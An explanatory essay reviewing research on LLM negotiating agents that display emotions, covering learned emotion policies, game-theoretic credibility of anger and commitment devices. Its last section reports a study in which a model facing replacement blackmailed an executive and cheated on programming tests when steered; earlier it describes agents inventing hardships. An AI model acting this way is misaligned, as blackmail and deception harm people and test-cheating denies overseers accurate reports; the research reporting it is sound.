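A better test is whether an opponent's emotion affects an agent that received no emotional instruction. In the experiment by Luca and colleagues, neutral buyers accepted a deal in 7.6% of negotiations with angry sellers, 16.4% with neutral ones and 27.2% with surprised ones. The buyers had identical instructions in all three cases, so something in the sellers' behaviour must have affected their decisions.

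Price could explain the result for angry sellers, who gave much smaller discounts than neutral sellers. It is a less obvious explanation for the success of surprised sellers, whose completed deals gave buyers an average discount of 17.5%, compared with 16.0% for neutral sellers. Perhaps a surprised tone made buyers more willing to settle. But these sellers also had instructions to ask for clarification when an offer was unexpected, and their questions could have kept the talks going until the two sides agreed on a price.

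The competition's rental exercise produced similar evidence. An agent that scored 50 points higher on warmth earned about 88 fewer points per completed deal, after the researchers controlled for its counterpart's manner. An agent whose counterpart scored 50 points higher on warmth earned about 84 more, so warm agents were in effect giving points to the other side.

The warm agents' prompts may simply have made them generous. The warmest agent that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Mr. Nice Guy, scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. As the seller of a chair, it asked for $100. The buyer first argued that a shop had a similar chair for $120, which did not justify paying less than $100. Mr. Nice Guy thanked the buyer and lowered its price to $90, then $85, and finally accepted $80 as a gesture of goodwill, although the buyer had never raised its offer above $80.

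The buyer might also have held out because Mr. Nice Guy seemed so accommodating. If agents reason as van Kleef's sellers did about happy buyers, warmth works as a signal but costs the sender money. The published results can't distinguish this explanation from Mr. Nice Guy simply being generous.

There is clearer evidence that tone spreads between agents. Agents expressed more gratitude and positive sentiment when their counterpart's prompt was warmer, even after the researchers controlled for the warmth of the agents' own prompts. These effects were smaller than those of an agent's own prompt, but chance pairings can't explain them because every agent met every other. One agent's manner, or the offers that came with it, changed how the other wrote. These results don't establish whether it also changed the other agent's estimate of its opponent's limits.

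Language models may not adjust their bargaining much. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adapted to the situation and inferred the other side's position, while the models tended to aim for fixed points near one end of the possible range, whatever their leverage. An agent that ignores its own bargaining power may also ignore what an angry message implies about its opponent's power.

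Researchers could use van Kleef's method to test this. A program would choose the buyer's offers and decide when to leave, and a language model would only write the accompanying message, in an angry, warm or neutral manner chosen at random. After each message, the researchers could also ask the seller to estimate the most the buyer would pay, to test whether the emotional display worked by changing the seller's belief about that limit.

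Future experiments should also pit different models against each other. In both the experiment by Luca and colleagues and the MIT competition, every agent faced another copy of the same model. A model may respond to its own style of anger differently than another company's model or a person would.

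## Can an agent learn which emotion to show, and when?

An agent instructed to be angry responds to a generous offer as angrily as to an insulting one. To vary the emotion it shows, it needs an emotion policy, a rule that picks which emotion to display at each point in the negotiation. Researchers can write this rule by hand, or a program can learn it through reinforcement learning, by trying actions in simulated negotiations and increasingly choosing those that earn the most reward.

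Suppose a program is negotiating to buy the bicycle. The current state of the talks is that the seller has come down from $500 to $460 in two rounds. The policy picks an emotion, say disappointment, and a language model turns it into a message: "I'd hoped we would be closer by now. Would you take $420?" The seller's answer of $440 creates a new state, and the cycle repeats until they agree or give up. The program then receives a reward, such as the money it saved.

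The reward comes only at the end, after several displays, so it does not show which of them helped. The offers may also change with the displays, as in the experiments with fixed emotions, so the policy could learn to favour disappointment only because it leads the language model to propose a lower price.

Since March 2025, Yunbo Long and colleagues at the University of Cambridge have published a series of policies for choosing which emotion an agent shows. In most of them, the agent represents a creditor who wants a business to pay an overdue debt within days or weeks, while the business asks for months. Language models played both sides in the bargaining tests.

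### Rules written by hand

*EQ-Negotiator* (Liu, Long and Brintrup, 2025), the first paper in the series, pairs each of seven emotions a debtor might show with each of seven the creditor might show, and gives each side a payoff between 0 and 4 for every pair. The agent, acting as the creditor, identifies the debtor's emotion and displays whichever emotion has the highest payoff for itself. If the debtor is angry, an angry reply is worth 1, while surprise or a neutral manner is worth 2. Anger is never the creditor's best reply under these payoffs, which express the researchers' view of how emotions go together and do not measure money.

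If four of the debtor's last five messages show sadness, anger, fear or disgust, the agent can show anger, because it switches from the table to a hidden Markov model, which estimates a hidden state from what it can observe. In a later system with the same name, described in *EQ-Negotiator* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the hidden state is the creditor's strategic mode, which may be cooperative, confrontational, distressed or strategic. After each exchange, the program updates the probability of each mode, then picks the emotion with the best expected result.

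Long and colleagues tested this version on debtors who threatened, lied or refused to engage. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a company's own hardware, recovered debts better with the system than plain models more than ten times its size. The plain models had no emotional guidance, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from well-timed emotion rather than from having any guidance.

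### Searching for a better table

In *EmoDebt*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a program to tune the table. Each row is the emotion the creditor has just shown, each column is the one it might show next, and each entry is the probability of that change. In one of the resulting tables, a neutral creditor turned sad with probability 0.964, and an angry one returned to neutral with probability 0.782.

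The program starts from psychologists' estimates of how one emotion follows another in people. It makes 20 altered copies of the table, tries each in simulated debt negotiations, and scores them for reaching agreement, early payment and few rounds. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching when every trial is expensive. A statistical model predicts how well different tables would score and how uncertain each prediction is, and the program moves to the table with the largest expected improvement over the best so far. (The printed score divides by the number of days until payment, which would favour slow payers, but the text describes a multiplication.)

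With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, EmoDebt reached agreement in 99.7% of cases, and the debtor agreed to a payment period 1.7 times the creditor's target, compared with 8.3 times for a plain creditor. The paper gives the plain creditor's success rate as 88.2% in its results table but 68.2% in the text. It gives the average improvement in success as 46.2% in one place and 31.1% in another, while its table implies about 21%, or 14 percentage points.

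Long and colleagues also tried a creditor with randomly changing emotions. Its success rate fell to 72.8%, but when debtors agreed, they agreed to 3.6 times the target period. Random emotions thus achieved about 70% of EmoDebt's improvement in terms. A creditor that used the starting table without tuning did no better than the plain one, at 10.2 times the target. This is puzzling, because the starting table also mixes emotions widely, with no entry above 0.30. Something other than randomness may have differed between the two tests, or the results may be very noisy.

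Another limitation of EmoDebt's table is that it picks the creditor's next emotion from the creditor's last one, regardless of what the debtor has said or offered. The language model reads the debtor's message when it writes the reply, but the policy would move from neutral to sad whether the debtor had just refused to pay or had offered the full amount. The policy therefore learns an order in which to show emotions, but not which emotion suits the debtor's latest message.

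### How EvoEmo breeds emotion sequences

EvoEmo, a system for buyers, uses the same kind of table but finds it by imitating natural selection. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. Create 20 buyer policies, each with its own random sequences of emotions and a table of transitions.
2. Let each policy bargain. The policy draws an emotion from its table, and the language model playing the buyer receives it as an instruction and writes a message. A seller with no emotional instruction replies. Another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether the two have agreed, failed or should continue, for up to 30 turns.
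3. Score each policy by its reward.
4. Keep the best quarter unchanged, and choose parents for the rest, favouring those with high scores.
5. Cut the parents' emotion sequences and join the start of one to the end of another. Replace some emotions at random.
6. Count how often each emotion follows another in the new sequences, blend these frequencies into the old table, and start again.

The search ran for five generations. A failed negotiation scores zero, and a deal scores the buyer's savings divided by 1 plus the logarithm of the number of turns. Savings are the discount from the asking price, as a fraction of the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. If a bicycle is listed at $500 and cost the seller $380, a buyer who pays $430 has saved 70/120, or 0.58. That deal scores 0.21 if it takes six turns and 0.17 if it takes twelve. To score 0.21 in twelve turns, the buyer would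 have to get the price down to about $413.

Long and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers in all nine combinations, bargaining over 20 products from a collection of Craigslist negotiations. They compared buyers using EvoEmo with plain buyers and with buyers that kept one emotion throughout. EvoEmo buyers saved the most in every combination, reached agreement almost every time and needed fewer rounds. Buyers with a fixed negative emotion often saved more than plain ones but reached agreement less often. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded to anger and disgust, DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers to hardly any fixed emotion.

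The search seems to have helped, since savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five. But the researchers tested EvoEmo's policies against the same sellers the policies had evolved against, so the results do not show how they would do against a new one. The baselines also did not include a buyer with random emotions. When the researchers varied how freely the policy switched emotions, the most volatile setting saved the most (41.5%, against 18.1% for the most rigid), though it took more rounds. Unpredictability may therefore have contributed to the savings, along with the order of the emotions.

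In the printed dialogues, some buyers express sadness by inventing hardships, so a seller might concede because of the claimed facts rather than the emotion. A buyer bargaining over a $120 chandelier writes that it would have to "skip meals this month" and borrow from a friend. Another, buying a used car, pleads medical bills. The agents also lose track of who is speaking. In the chandelier dialogue, the buyer writes what looks like the seller's offer of $96 into its own message and accepts it. The seller then accepts $100, which the buyer had not offered, and the buyer thanks it and agrees.

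Some sellers pressure the buyer too, for instance by threatening to raise the price within five rounds. Long and colleagues attribute this to EvoEmo's optimisation, but the experiments they describe optimised only the buyers. The models playing the sellers probably applied this pressure without any training.

### Three advisers in place of one

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) combined several methods and let the policy respond to the opponent. Three advisers each recommend an emotion. The game-theory adviser uses the payoff table from EQ-Negotiator. The reinforcement learning adviser keeps a running estimate of how well each emotion works, given both sides' current emotions, the stage of the talks and whether the gap between offers is large or small. The coherence adviser is a language model that rates whether a change of emotion would seem natural and useful.

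A coordinating program adds up the advisers' confidence in each emotion, weighted by how reliable each adviser has been. If the game-theory adviser has a weight of 0.5 and favours neutrality with confidence 0.6, it contributes 0.30 to neutrality. If the other two each have a weight of 0.25 and favour sadness with confidence 0.8, together they contribute 0.40 to sadness, and the agent displays sadness. After each negotiation, the program raises the weight of advisers whose advice coincided with good results. During a negotiation, it adjusts the weights by how closely each adviser agreed with the selected emotion, so an adviser can gain influence by agreeing with the majority even if the majority is wrong.

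The researchers tested the system on debt negotiation and three new exercises, in which an agent schedules surgery, coordinates a disaster rescue or persuades a student to go to bed. With GPT-4o-mini on both sides, EmoMAS scored 14.8% on debt outcomes and the plain model scored 14.5%, although EmoMAS reached agreement in every case, compared with 90% for the plain model. In surgery, the scores were 86.4% and 85.7%. The advantage was larger with students, at 75.6% against 57.3%, but a plain model instructed to choose an emotion scored 71.3%. Most of these differences are small relative to the uncertainty. For example, the 95% confidence interval for EmoMAS in surgery ran from 59% to 100%.

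EmoMAS looked better against hostile opponents. When patients used pressure tactics in the surgery exercise, it reached agreement in 50% of cases, compared with 20% for the plain model. The game-theory and reinforcement learning advisers optimised emotion for reward alone, and when working by themselves they often addressed frightened disaster victims in a happy tone.

### EmoDistill separates the choice of emotion from the wording

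All these systems leave the wording to an unmodified language model. A policy may select anger at the right moment, but the model may then write an angry message that concedes too much. In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained one program to pick the emotion and another to put it into words.

The researchers first recorded negotiations in four domains (debt, disaster rescue, hospital surgery and student bedtimes). They ran 80 scenarios per domain 100 times each, which gave 8,000 recordings per domain. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, played both sides. In each round the agent received one of 28 emotions at random, ranging from anger and grief to curiosity and pride, while the opponent stayed neutral. All later training used these recordings, which is much cheaper than running new negotiations after every adjustment. The researchers put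 the cost of the recordings, scoring and main tests at about $45.

Each recording has a reward based on how the offers moved:

reward = sum over rounds of (1 − *t*/30) × (opponent's concession − agent's concession), plus 2 for a deal or minus 2 for no deal

*t* is the round number, and concessions are fractions of the gap between the opponent's opening position and the agent's target. Suppose a creditor wants payment in 20 days and the debtor asks for 120, a gap of 100 days. In round three, the debtor comes down to 90 days and the creditor moves up to 30. The debtor has conceded 0.30 and the creditor 0.10, so the round earns 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18. The same exchange in round 15 would earn 0.10.

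The reward depends far more on reaching a deal than on its terms. An agent that gives up the whole gap loses at most about 1 point for its concessions and gains 2 for the deal, so it scores at least about +1. An agent that wins nearly the whole gap but fails to reach a deal scores about −1 at best.

The emotion selector learns from these rewards by implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from recordings. For each state of the talks, it estimates how much better or worse than usual the talks went after each emotion, and favours the emotions with higher estimates. It relies on choices that appear in the recordings because it cannot try others.

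The phrasing program is a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers trained in two stages. Qwen3.5-Plus scored every recorded message from 1 to 10 for being firm while keeping a deal in reach. In the first stage, the researchers ranked the messages by this score plus half the reward of the whole negotiation, and trained the model to imitate the top quarter. In the second, called Judge Policy Optimization, they compared each message's score with the average for its scenario, and adjusted the model to write more like the above-average messages and less like the below-average ones. They limited each adjustment so that the model stayed close to what it had learned by imitation.

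The judge's scores are not always sensible. In one printed case, a creditor facing a request for 79 days moves its own demand from 23 days to 20, and then to 18. The creditor wanted fewer days, so both moves were tougher demands, but the published summary of the judge's reasons praises the first as a calibrated concession and criticises the second as too large.

### How much of the gain comes from emotion?

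The researchers tested each version on 20 new scenarios per domain, with Qwen3.5-Plus as the opponent. Their main measure, utility, is the percentage of the gap that the agent won, with failed negotiations counted as zero. In the hospital and disaster domains, the agent scores by getting a patient or a trapped survivor to accept a longer wait.

| Agent | Debt | Disaster | Hospital | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
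| Plain large model | 5.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 45.9 |
| Plain small model | 8.8 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 15.0 |
| Large model, random emotions | 40.6 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Large model, emotion selector | 63.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 47.9 |
| Small model, selector and imitation | 69.8 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 51.7 |
| Full EmoDistill | 72.2 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Small model, same two stages without emotion | 38.4 | 64.2 | 23.7 | 45.9 |

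In debt negotiations, EmoDistill raised utility from 5.0 for the plain large model to 72.2. Random emotions alone raised it to 40.6, accounting for just over half of the gain. Choosing the emotions with the selector added another 23 points, and training a small model to phrase them added about 9.

Random emotions probably helped so much because the plain model gave in too easily. It reached agreement in half of the debt negotiations, and in those it won only 10% of the gap. With random emotions, it reached agreement in 85% and won about 48% of the gap. Language models learn in training to be polite and accommodating, and nearly any instruction that disrupts this habit could help a creditor. Results from the other domains fit this explanation. The plain large model had the most room to improve in debt negotiations, and random emotions did not improve on it in any other domain.

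Like the prompts Luca and colleagues used, the emotion instructions contained bargaining advice. For disapproval, the model had to use language that "explicitly states the offer is unacceptable as stated". For confusion, it had to question the other side's reasons, and even for admiration it had to keep pressing its position. A randomly chosen emotion therefore often came with an instruction to be firm. To separate the effects of emotion and advice, researchers could randomly assign some agents only the advice and others only the emotion.

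Long and colleagues rely mainly on another comparison. When they repeated the two training stages without emotion labels, utility in debt fell from 72.2 to 38.4. This comparison exaggerates the value of emotion, because the recordings still came from a model with emotional instructions. The small model had to imitate angry, fearful and joyful messages without knowing which was which, and the researchers acknowledge that this would confuse it. A fairer comparison would train the model on recordings made without emotions, or with labels for tactics instead. The final training stage also hurt the version without labels, lowering its score from 55.0 after imitation alone to 38.4.

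In the disaster domain, unlike in the debt domain, training without emotion labels scored higher than the full method (64.2 versus 30.0).

In the hospital domain, the selector reached agreement in all 20 cases, after about three rounds on average, but scored 0.0 because it won nothing in any of them. This is probably because the reward formula gives an agent credit for closing a deal even on the other side's terms. The plain model already closed every hospital deal, so the selector could only have improved on it by winning better terms.

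With only 20 scenarios, a few cases can decide the result. The spread of the hospital scores implies that each negotiation ended in total victory or total defeat, so EmoDistill's 45.0 means 9 wins out of 20 and the plain large model's 35.0 means 7. The difference in debt is far too large to be chance, but the full method's advantage over imitation alone (72.2 against 69.8) could easily be luck.

A larger test used 100 new debt scenarios with DeepSeek-V3 as the debtor. EmoDistill scored 65.1, while six versions of the small model trained on the same recordings by other standard methods scored between 39.8 and 58.3. Its lead over the best two was not statistically significant. The paper does not state whether the rival versions received emotion labels, so this test provides more evidence about the training method than about emotion.

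The printed dialogues raise a more basic doubt about whether the agents reached the deals at all. In Long and colleagues' example of why emotion matters, the creditor angrily demands payment in 24 days. The debtor apologises and asks for 152. The creditor replies that it is confused and asks why the debtor needs so long. The paper then records a deal at 24 days after three rounds, though the debtor never accepts that figure. Two examples from the training recordings also end without a visible acceptance. In one, a trapped survivor says he can last at most 65 minutes, but the recorded result is the rescue coordinator's full target of 90.

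The researchers may have left out the closing messages. But if the program that judged the outcomes sometimes counted a firm demand as a deal, the error would have favoured agents that make firm demands, and it could account for some of the gap between emotional and polite agents. Readers of the recorded dialogues could check this by counting how many of the deals both sides accepted.

### New opponents and new domains

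An emotion policy is of little use if it works only on the opponent it trained with. Long and colleagues tested the debt agents against three models not used in training, and the creditor was always the same small model.

| Debtor | Plain | Selector only | Selector and imitation | Full EmoDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (large) | 27.8 | 19.4 | 54.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o (large) | 35.6 | 44.1 | 59.9 | 68.9 |
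| Qwen2.5-3B (small) | 18.0 | 62.1 | 17.2 | 13.3 |

EmoDistill scored 68.9 against each of the two large models, nearly as much as against the one it had trained with. Both were old by late 2026, so a current model might resist better. Against the small model, the full agent reached a deal in only a quarter of the negotiations and scored 13.3, below the plain agent. The selector on its own scored 62.1, so the learned wording did not transfer, while the choice of emotions still worked or at least did no harm. The reason is unclear, but the small debtor may have misunderstood sentences that a large one understood, or it may have been less inclined to agree.

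Against DeepSeek, the small creditor got 32.8 with random emotions, only slightly more than the 27.8 it got with the plain version. Random emotions raised the deal rate from 50% to 95%, but the terms were worse. The large effect of random emotions in the main test may therefore be specific to the plain version of Qwen3.5-Plus and its tendency to concede.

The wording stage also depends less on its judge than one might expect. When DeepSeek-V3 scored the training messages instead of Qwen, it ordered only 59.3% of pairs the same way as Qwen and reversed 36.9%. Yet the agent trained on its scores did almost as well (63.5 against 68.9, a difference within chance). This eases the concern that EmoDistill merely suits one judge's preferences. It also suggests that the judge's finer distinctions add little to what the agent learns by imitation.

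Agents still reached deals in unfamiliar domains, but usually on worse terms. The agent trained on debt scored 9.8 with students, while the one trained on students scored 52.6. But in debt, agents from the other three domains scored between 56 and 64, even though two of them had learned to push for longer periods and a creditor wants shorter ones. If training on surgery or disaster rescue prepares an agent to collect debt nearly as well as training on debt does, much of what the agents learned in those two domains was probably a general readiness to hold out.

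Most of these tests also paired the trained agent with an untrained opponent. When Long and colleagues had versions of the debt agent negotiate with each other, no pairing reached a deal more than 15% of the time. Two plain agents reached a deal only 5% of the time, so training cannot be the only cause of the failures. But two full EmoDistill agents reached only 15%, which suggests that the policy's success depends on the opponent conceding.

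## Why would an opponent believe a machine's anger?

Suppose the bicycle seller learns that the buyer is a program, and that it displays anger because anger lowered prices in training. From its angry message he can infer what worked on other sellers, but perhaps nothing about what this buyer will pay. People can fake anger too, so the same doubt applies to them, though less strongly. Economists explained decades ago why believing them might still make sense.

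### Anger as a commitment

A threat to walk away from a good deal is hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that bargainers can make such threats believable by limiting their own freedom to back down. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army to convince the enemy that he will never retreat. They apply the same reasoning to a house seller who responds furiously to a low offer, demands the list price and storms out when the buyer quibbles. A calm seller would come back and take the best price on offer. If this seller is too angry to do that, the buyer must pay more or lose the house.

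Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), developed the idea into a theory of emotion. Frank argued that natural selection shaped passions such as rage to work as commitments. Someone who can't help retaliating sometimes suffers badly for it, but benefits whenever other people expect the anger and avoid provoking it.

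Anger can make a threat credible only if it is hard to fake, or everyone would display it. It also has to make people carry out their threats even when doing so hurts them. *Predictably Angry* tested two related assumptions, that observers can tell in advance who will get angry and that anger goes with destructive behaviour. Observers saw pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person who had rejected a low offer in an ultimatum game and one who had accepted. *The Strategic Display of Emotions* (Chen, Hopfensitz and colleagues, 2019) cites it among several studies in which people predicted strangers' behaviour from photographs slightly better than chance.

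In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* (2014), anger raised offers only when proposers had reason to doubt the threat behind a demand. People played an ultimatum game online for one dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer read a demand from the responder and watched a short video of her face. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers had reason to doubt she would insist on it, and they offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference on average. If anger had merely unsettled the proposers, it should have raised their offers in both cases.

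In the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*, lead researcher Lawrence Reed gives the usual explanation that faces are harder to control than words. But the proposers in his study gave way to a responder played by an actress whom the researchers had trained to look angry.

By default, an opponent has little reason to believe a program's anger. The program loses nothing by printing angry words, and printing them does not make it any less likely to accept the next offer.

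### How much faking can the signal survive?

Suppose a seller has an item that cost him 60, and he can either hold his price at 90 or drop it to 70. With probability 0.4 the buyer is resolved, meaning she will pay at most 70. Otherwise she is soft, and would pay 90 if she had to. The seller can't tell which she is.

If the seller holds his price, he earns 30 from a soft buyer and nothing from a resolved one, so he expects to earn 0.6 × 30 = 18. If he drops the price, either buyer accepts and he earns 10. He therefore holds his price and loses the sale when the buyer is resolved.

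Suppose that resolved buyers show anger and soft buyers never do. The seller drops his price for an angry buyer, since holding firm would earn him nothing, and keeps it high for a calm one. His expected profit rises to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22, so he benefits from being able to read honest anger, even though he concedes to angry buyers.

A soft buyer would like to look angry too, because it would save her 20. Let *f* be the share of soft buyers who fake. Angry buyers then make up 0.4 + 0.6*f* of all buyers, and 0.6*f* of all buyers are angry but soft. Dropping the price earns 10 from every angry buyer, while holding earns 30 from the soft ones alone. The seller should drop only if

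10 × (0.4 + 0.6*f*) ≥ 30 × 0.6*f*

which simplifies to 4 ≥ 12*f*, or *f* ≤ 1/3.

| Share of soft buyers who fake | Chance that an angry buyer is soft | Expected profit from holding against anger | Profit from dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| One sixth | 20% | 6 | 10 |
| One third | 33% | 10 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 50% | 15 | 10 |
| All | 60% | 18 | 10 |

Among people, faking might stay below one third, since some are poor actors and others dislike pretending. But any soft buyer with a language model can send a convincing angry message. Once they all do, the seller can learn nothing from anger, so he holds his price, as he did at the start.

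To deter a soft buyer, the expected cost of a false display must be at least the 20 it would save her. If one fake in four is detected, the penalty must be at least 80, because 0.25 × 80 = 20. The penalty should fall only on false displays. A fee on every angry message would stop resolved buyers from sending them in this example, since a buyer whose limit is 70 gains nothing by paying 70 and would not pay a fee to get that price.

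A smaller cost makes anger partly believable. Suppose faking costs 5, whether or not it works. If the seller always gave way to anger, every soft buyer would spend 5 to save 20, and the seller would do better to hold firm. If the seller never gave way, no soft buyer would fake, and anger would again be a reliable signal. The two sides are in balance when a third of soft buyers fake and the seller gives way to a quarter of angry buyers, because a one-in-four chance of saving 20 is worth the 5 that faking costs.

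### When people have a reason to fake

Andrade and Ho (2009), in *Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions*, measured how much people exaggerate their anger when doing so might earn them more money. According to innovations-report's *Don’t Worry, be Angry*, one person in each pair first divided $10, the other had to accept the split, and every divider kept the larger share. The receivers then rated their anger on a 101-point scale. Next, the same pairs played an ultimatum game for $10, and the receivers rated their anger again just before the offer. The half who knew that the proposer would see this second rating inflated it. Proposers made better offers to angrier receivers, but strategy+business notes that Andrade and Ho did not specify how much better.

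In a follow-up experiment, proposers who believed the ratings again offered more to angrier receivers. Those who noticed that receivers could be exaggerating ignored the ratings completely, which is what the seller should do when every soft buyer can fake anger.

People don't always choose anger, however. In the first experiment in *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining* (van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues, 2018), 39 students received an offer of 20 out of 100 chips and rated how angry and how disappointed they felt. They then sent ratings to the other player, who could revise the offer. On average, they reported more disappointment than they felt (74 versus about 60 on a 100-point scale), but about as much anger as they felt (38 versus 40). Across the three experiments, people exaggerated disappointment more than anger, especially when the other side had more power.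 Disappointment appeals to the other side's guilt and carries no threat of retaliation, so the other side doesn't have to believe that the sender would give up money out of spite.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a "manager" looked at photographs of two "workers" and gave one of them a task. Some workers wanted the task and others preferred to avoid it. Each worker had posed for a happy photograph and an angry one, and chose which to send. Workers sent the angry one 44% of the time when they wanted to avoid the task, and 21% of the time when they wanted it. Showing the angry photograph instead of the happy one lowered a worker's chance of getting the task by 13 percentage points. But the managers did not know that the experimenters had asked the workers to pose.

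To explain this, Chen and colleagues propose a model in which workers lose more by pretending the further their display is from the truth. Suppose a worker who gets an unwanted task loses 4. If everyone looks equally angry, each worker has a 50% chance of getting it, for an expected loss of 2. The most cooperative worker has to pretend the most. If she loses 1 by pretending, her total expected loss is 3, less than the 4 she would lose by showing her true face and getting the task for certain. Everyone then shows the same angry face, and the manager learns nothing. If she loses 3 by pretending, her total expected loss is 5, so she would rather be honest, and the manager can begin to learn from the workers' faces.

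For people, the drawbacks of faking anger include the effort, guilt and backlash found in earlier experiments. A program faces none of these unless someone arranges for it to, so the remaining problem is how to penalize its false displays or give its anger real consequences.

### Reputation

Repeated dealings can supply the missing penalty for bluffing. Suppose a buyer whose bluff has been exposed does worse by 4 in every later negotiation because nobody believes her. Her losses match the 20 she saved after five later negotiations. If only half of all bluffs are exposed, her expected losses match it after ten.

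A seller who drops his price to 70 never finds out whether the angry buyer was bluffing and would have paid 90. To find out, he has to hold his price against some angry buyers, which costs him 10 whenever the buyer was not bluffing. An agent can therefore earn a reputation for meaning its anger only by leaving when sellers test it this way. Luca and colleagues' angry buyers would have passed this test, but their willingness to leave meant they bought almost nothing.

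Software could build a reputation faster than a person can. If thousands of copies of an agent behave alike, sellers can pool their experience and soon learn how often its anger ends in a walkout. But the company that runs the agent can change its instructions overnight or relaunch it under a new name, so sellers would do better to track the company than the agent.

Reputation also does not make anger credible when the agent has no later negotiations in which its reputation would matter. The competition agent Pilot saved its anger for the final negotiation, when an opponent who knew its strategy would have had the least reason to believe it.

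### Deposits

A deposit can impose a cost even in a single negotiation. The buyer's agent could leave money with a third party and lose it if an auditor finds that its owner was willing to pay more than 70. A deposit of 20 is enough to deter a soft buyer if the auditor checks every case, but the deposit must be 80 if the auditor checks one in four. A resolved buyer gets her money back, so the scheme costs her little. The scheme works only if the auditor can discover the owner's real limit, which may exist only in the owner's head.

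Another kind of deposit avoids this difficulty. The agent could agree to forfeit money if it pays more than 70, whatever its owner's limit. A soft buyer whose limit was exactly 90 would then rather leave than pay 90, because she would also lose the deposit. This contract works like Schelling's burned bridge. The seller doesn't need to know whether the buyer was already resolved, because the deposit has made her so.

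Sellers would dislike this because every soft buyer could do it. Sellers would then earn 10 from each sale instead of the 18 they expected from holding. A seller might respond by making a deposit first, which he forfeits if he sells for less than 90. If each side makes a deposit without knowing about the other's, they reach an impasse even though any price between 60 and 90 would have suited both. The buyer and seller could also get round a badly written contract, for example by agreeing on 70 for the item and 20 for delivery.

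Anger makes neither arrangement more credible. An agent with a deposit at stake could state its limit politely, and the seller would have the same reason to believe it.

### Code that the opponent can read

A program can also commit itself in a way that people can't, by letting its opponent read its instructions. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this could sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that the players meet only once. Each player submits a program, a computer runs both, and each program can read the other's text. Both players submit this one:

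1. If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

In the version of the game described earlier, both players earn 6. A player who submits any other program triggers the second line and earns at most 3. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

He extended the result to other games with any number of players. Each program contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player who might depart from it. These programs can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies could produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure while the others tried to minimise that player's payoff.

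In the price example, the seller and a soft buyer can each refuse to trade, so if the seller knows the buyer is soft, readable programs could support any price from 60 to 90. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that a threat in code can be believable, but it does not determine who gets the better deal. The simple program also requires an exact match, so two programs that would behave identically but differ by one character end up defecting.

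The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to the others, but the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* addresses this with programs that can reveal private information conditionally. A buyer's agent might prove that its limit is 70, but only to a seller's agent whose code prevents it from using this against the buyer.

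A language model is harder to inspect than a few lines of code. It consists mostly of billions of learned numbers, and the seller can't tell from reading them whether it will refuse an offer of 90. A developer could instead put a short rule outside the model that blocks any payment above 70. The seller could understand that rule, but he would also need to know that it was running and that the owner couldn't remove it. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by having one computer run the same text that each program reads.

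*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that writers on AI often used the idea of systems checking each other's source code as shorthand for a more general ability to understand how another system works. For a language model, that would mean examining its computations.

### Anger inside the model

Anger commits people because it changes what they do as well as what they say. A language model might contain something that plays a similar role. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across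 all emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared when the model read other text, or add it to the model's activations, a technique called steering.

Steering changed the model's actions. In one test, the model played a company's AI assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. A small boost to the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while the same boost to the "calm" vector reduced it to zero.

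Slightly boosting the model's anger made blackmail more common, but a strong boost made it less common, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten. A bargainer's anger has to leave the other side a reason to give in. If a buying agent is so angry that it will leave at any price, the seller has no reason to lower the price.

These experiments suggest that an internal state could commit a model to behaviour that harms its own interests, though they tested blackmail, cheating on programming tests and flattery, not bargaining. An opponent who sees only the model's messages can't observe such a state. On one programming task, boosting the "desperate" vector made the model cheat in every run, up from 30%, yet its text showed no clear sign of desperation. Angry text isn't reliable evidence of an internal state either, since a model can write it because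 it was instructed to.

An independent auditor with access to the activations could confirm that the anger vector was active while the agent wrote its complaint. The auditor could also steer the vector up and down in practice negotiations to test whether it makes the agent more likely to refuse a price of 90. Together, these results would be much better evidence than the agent's words.

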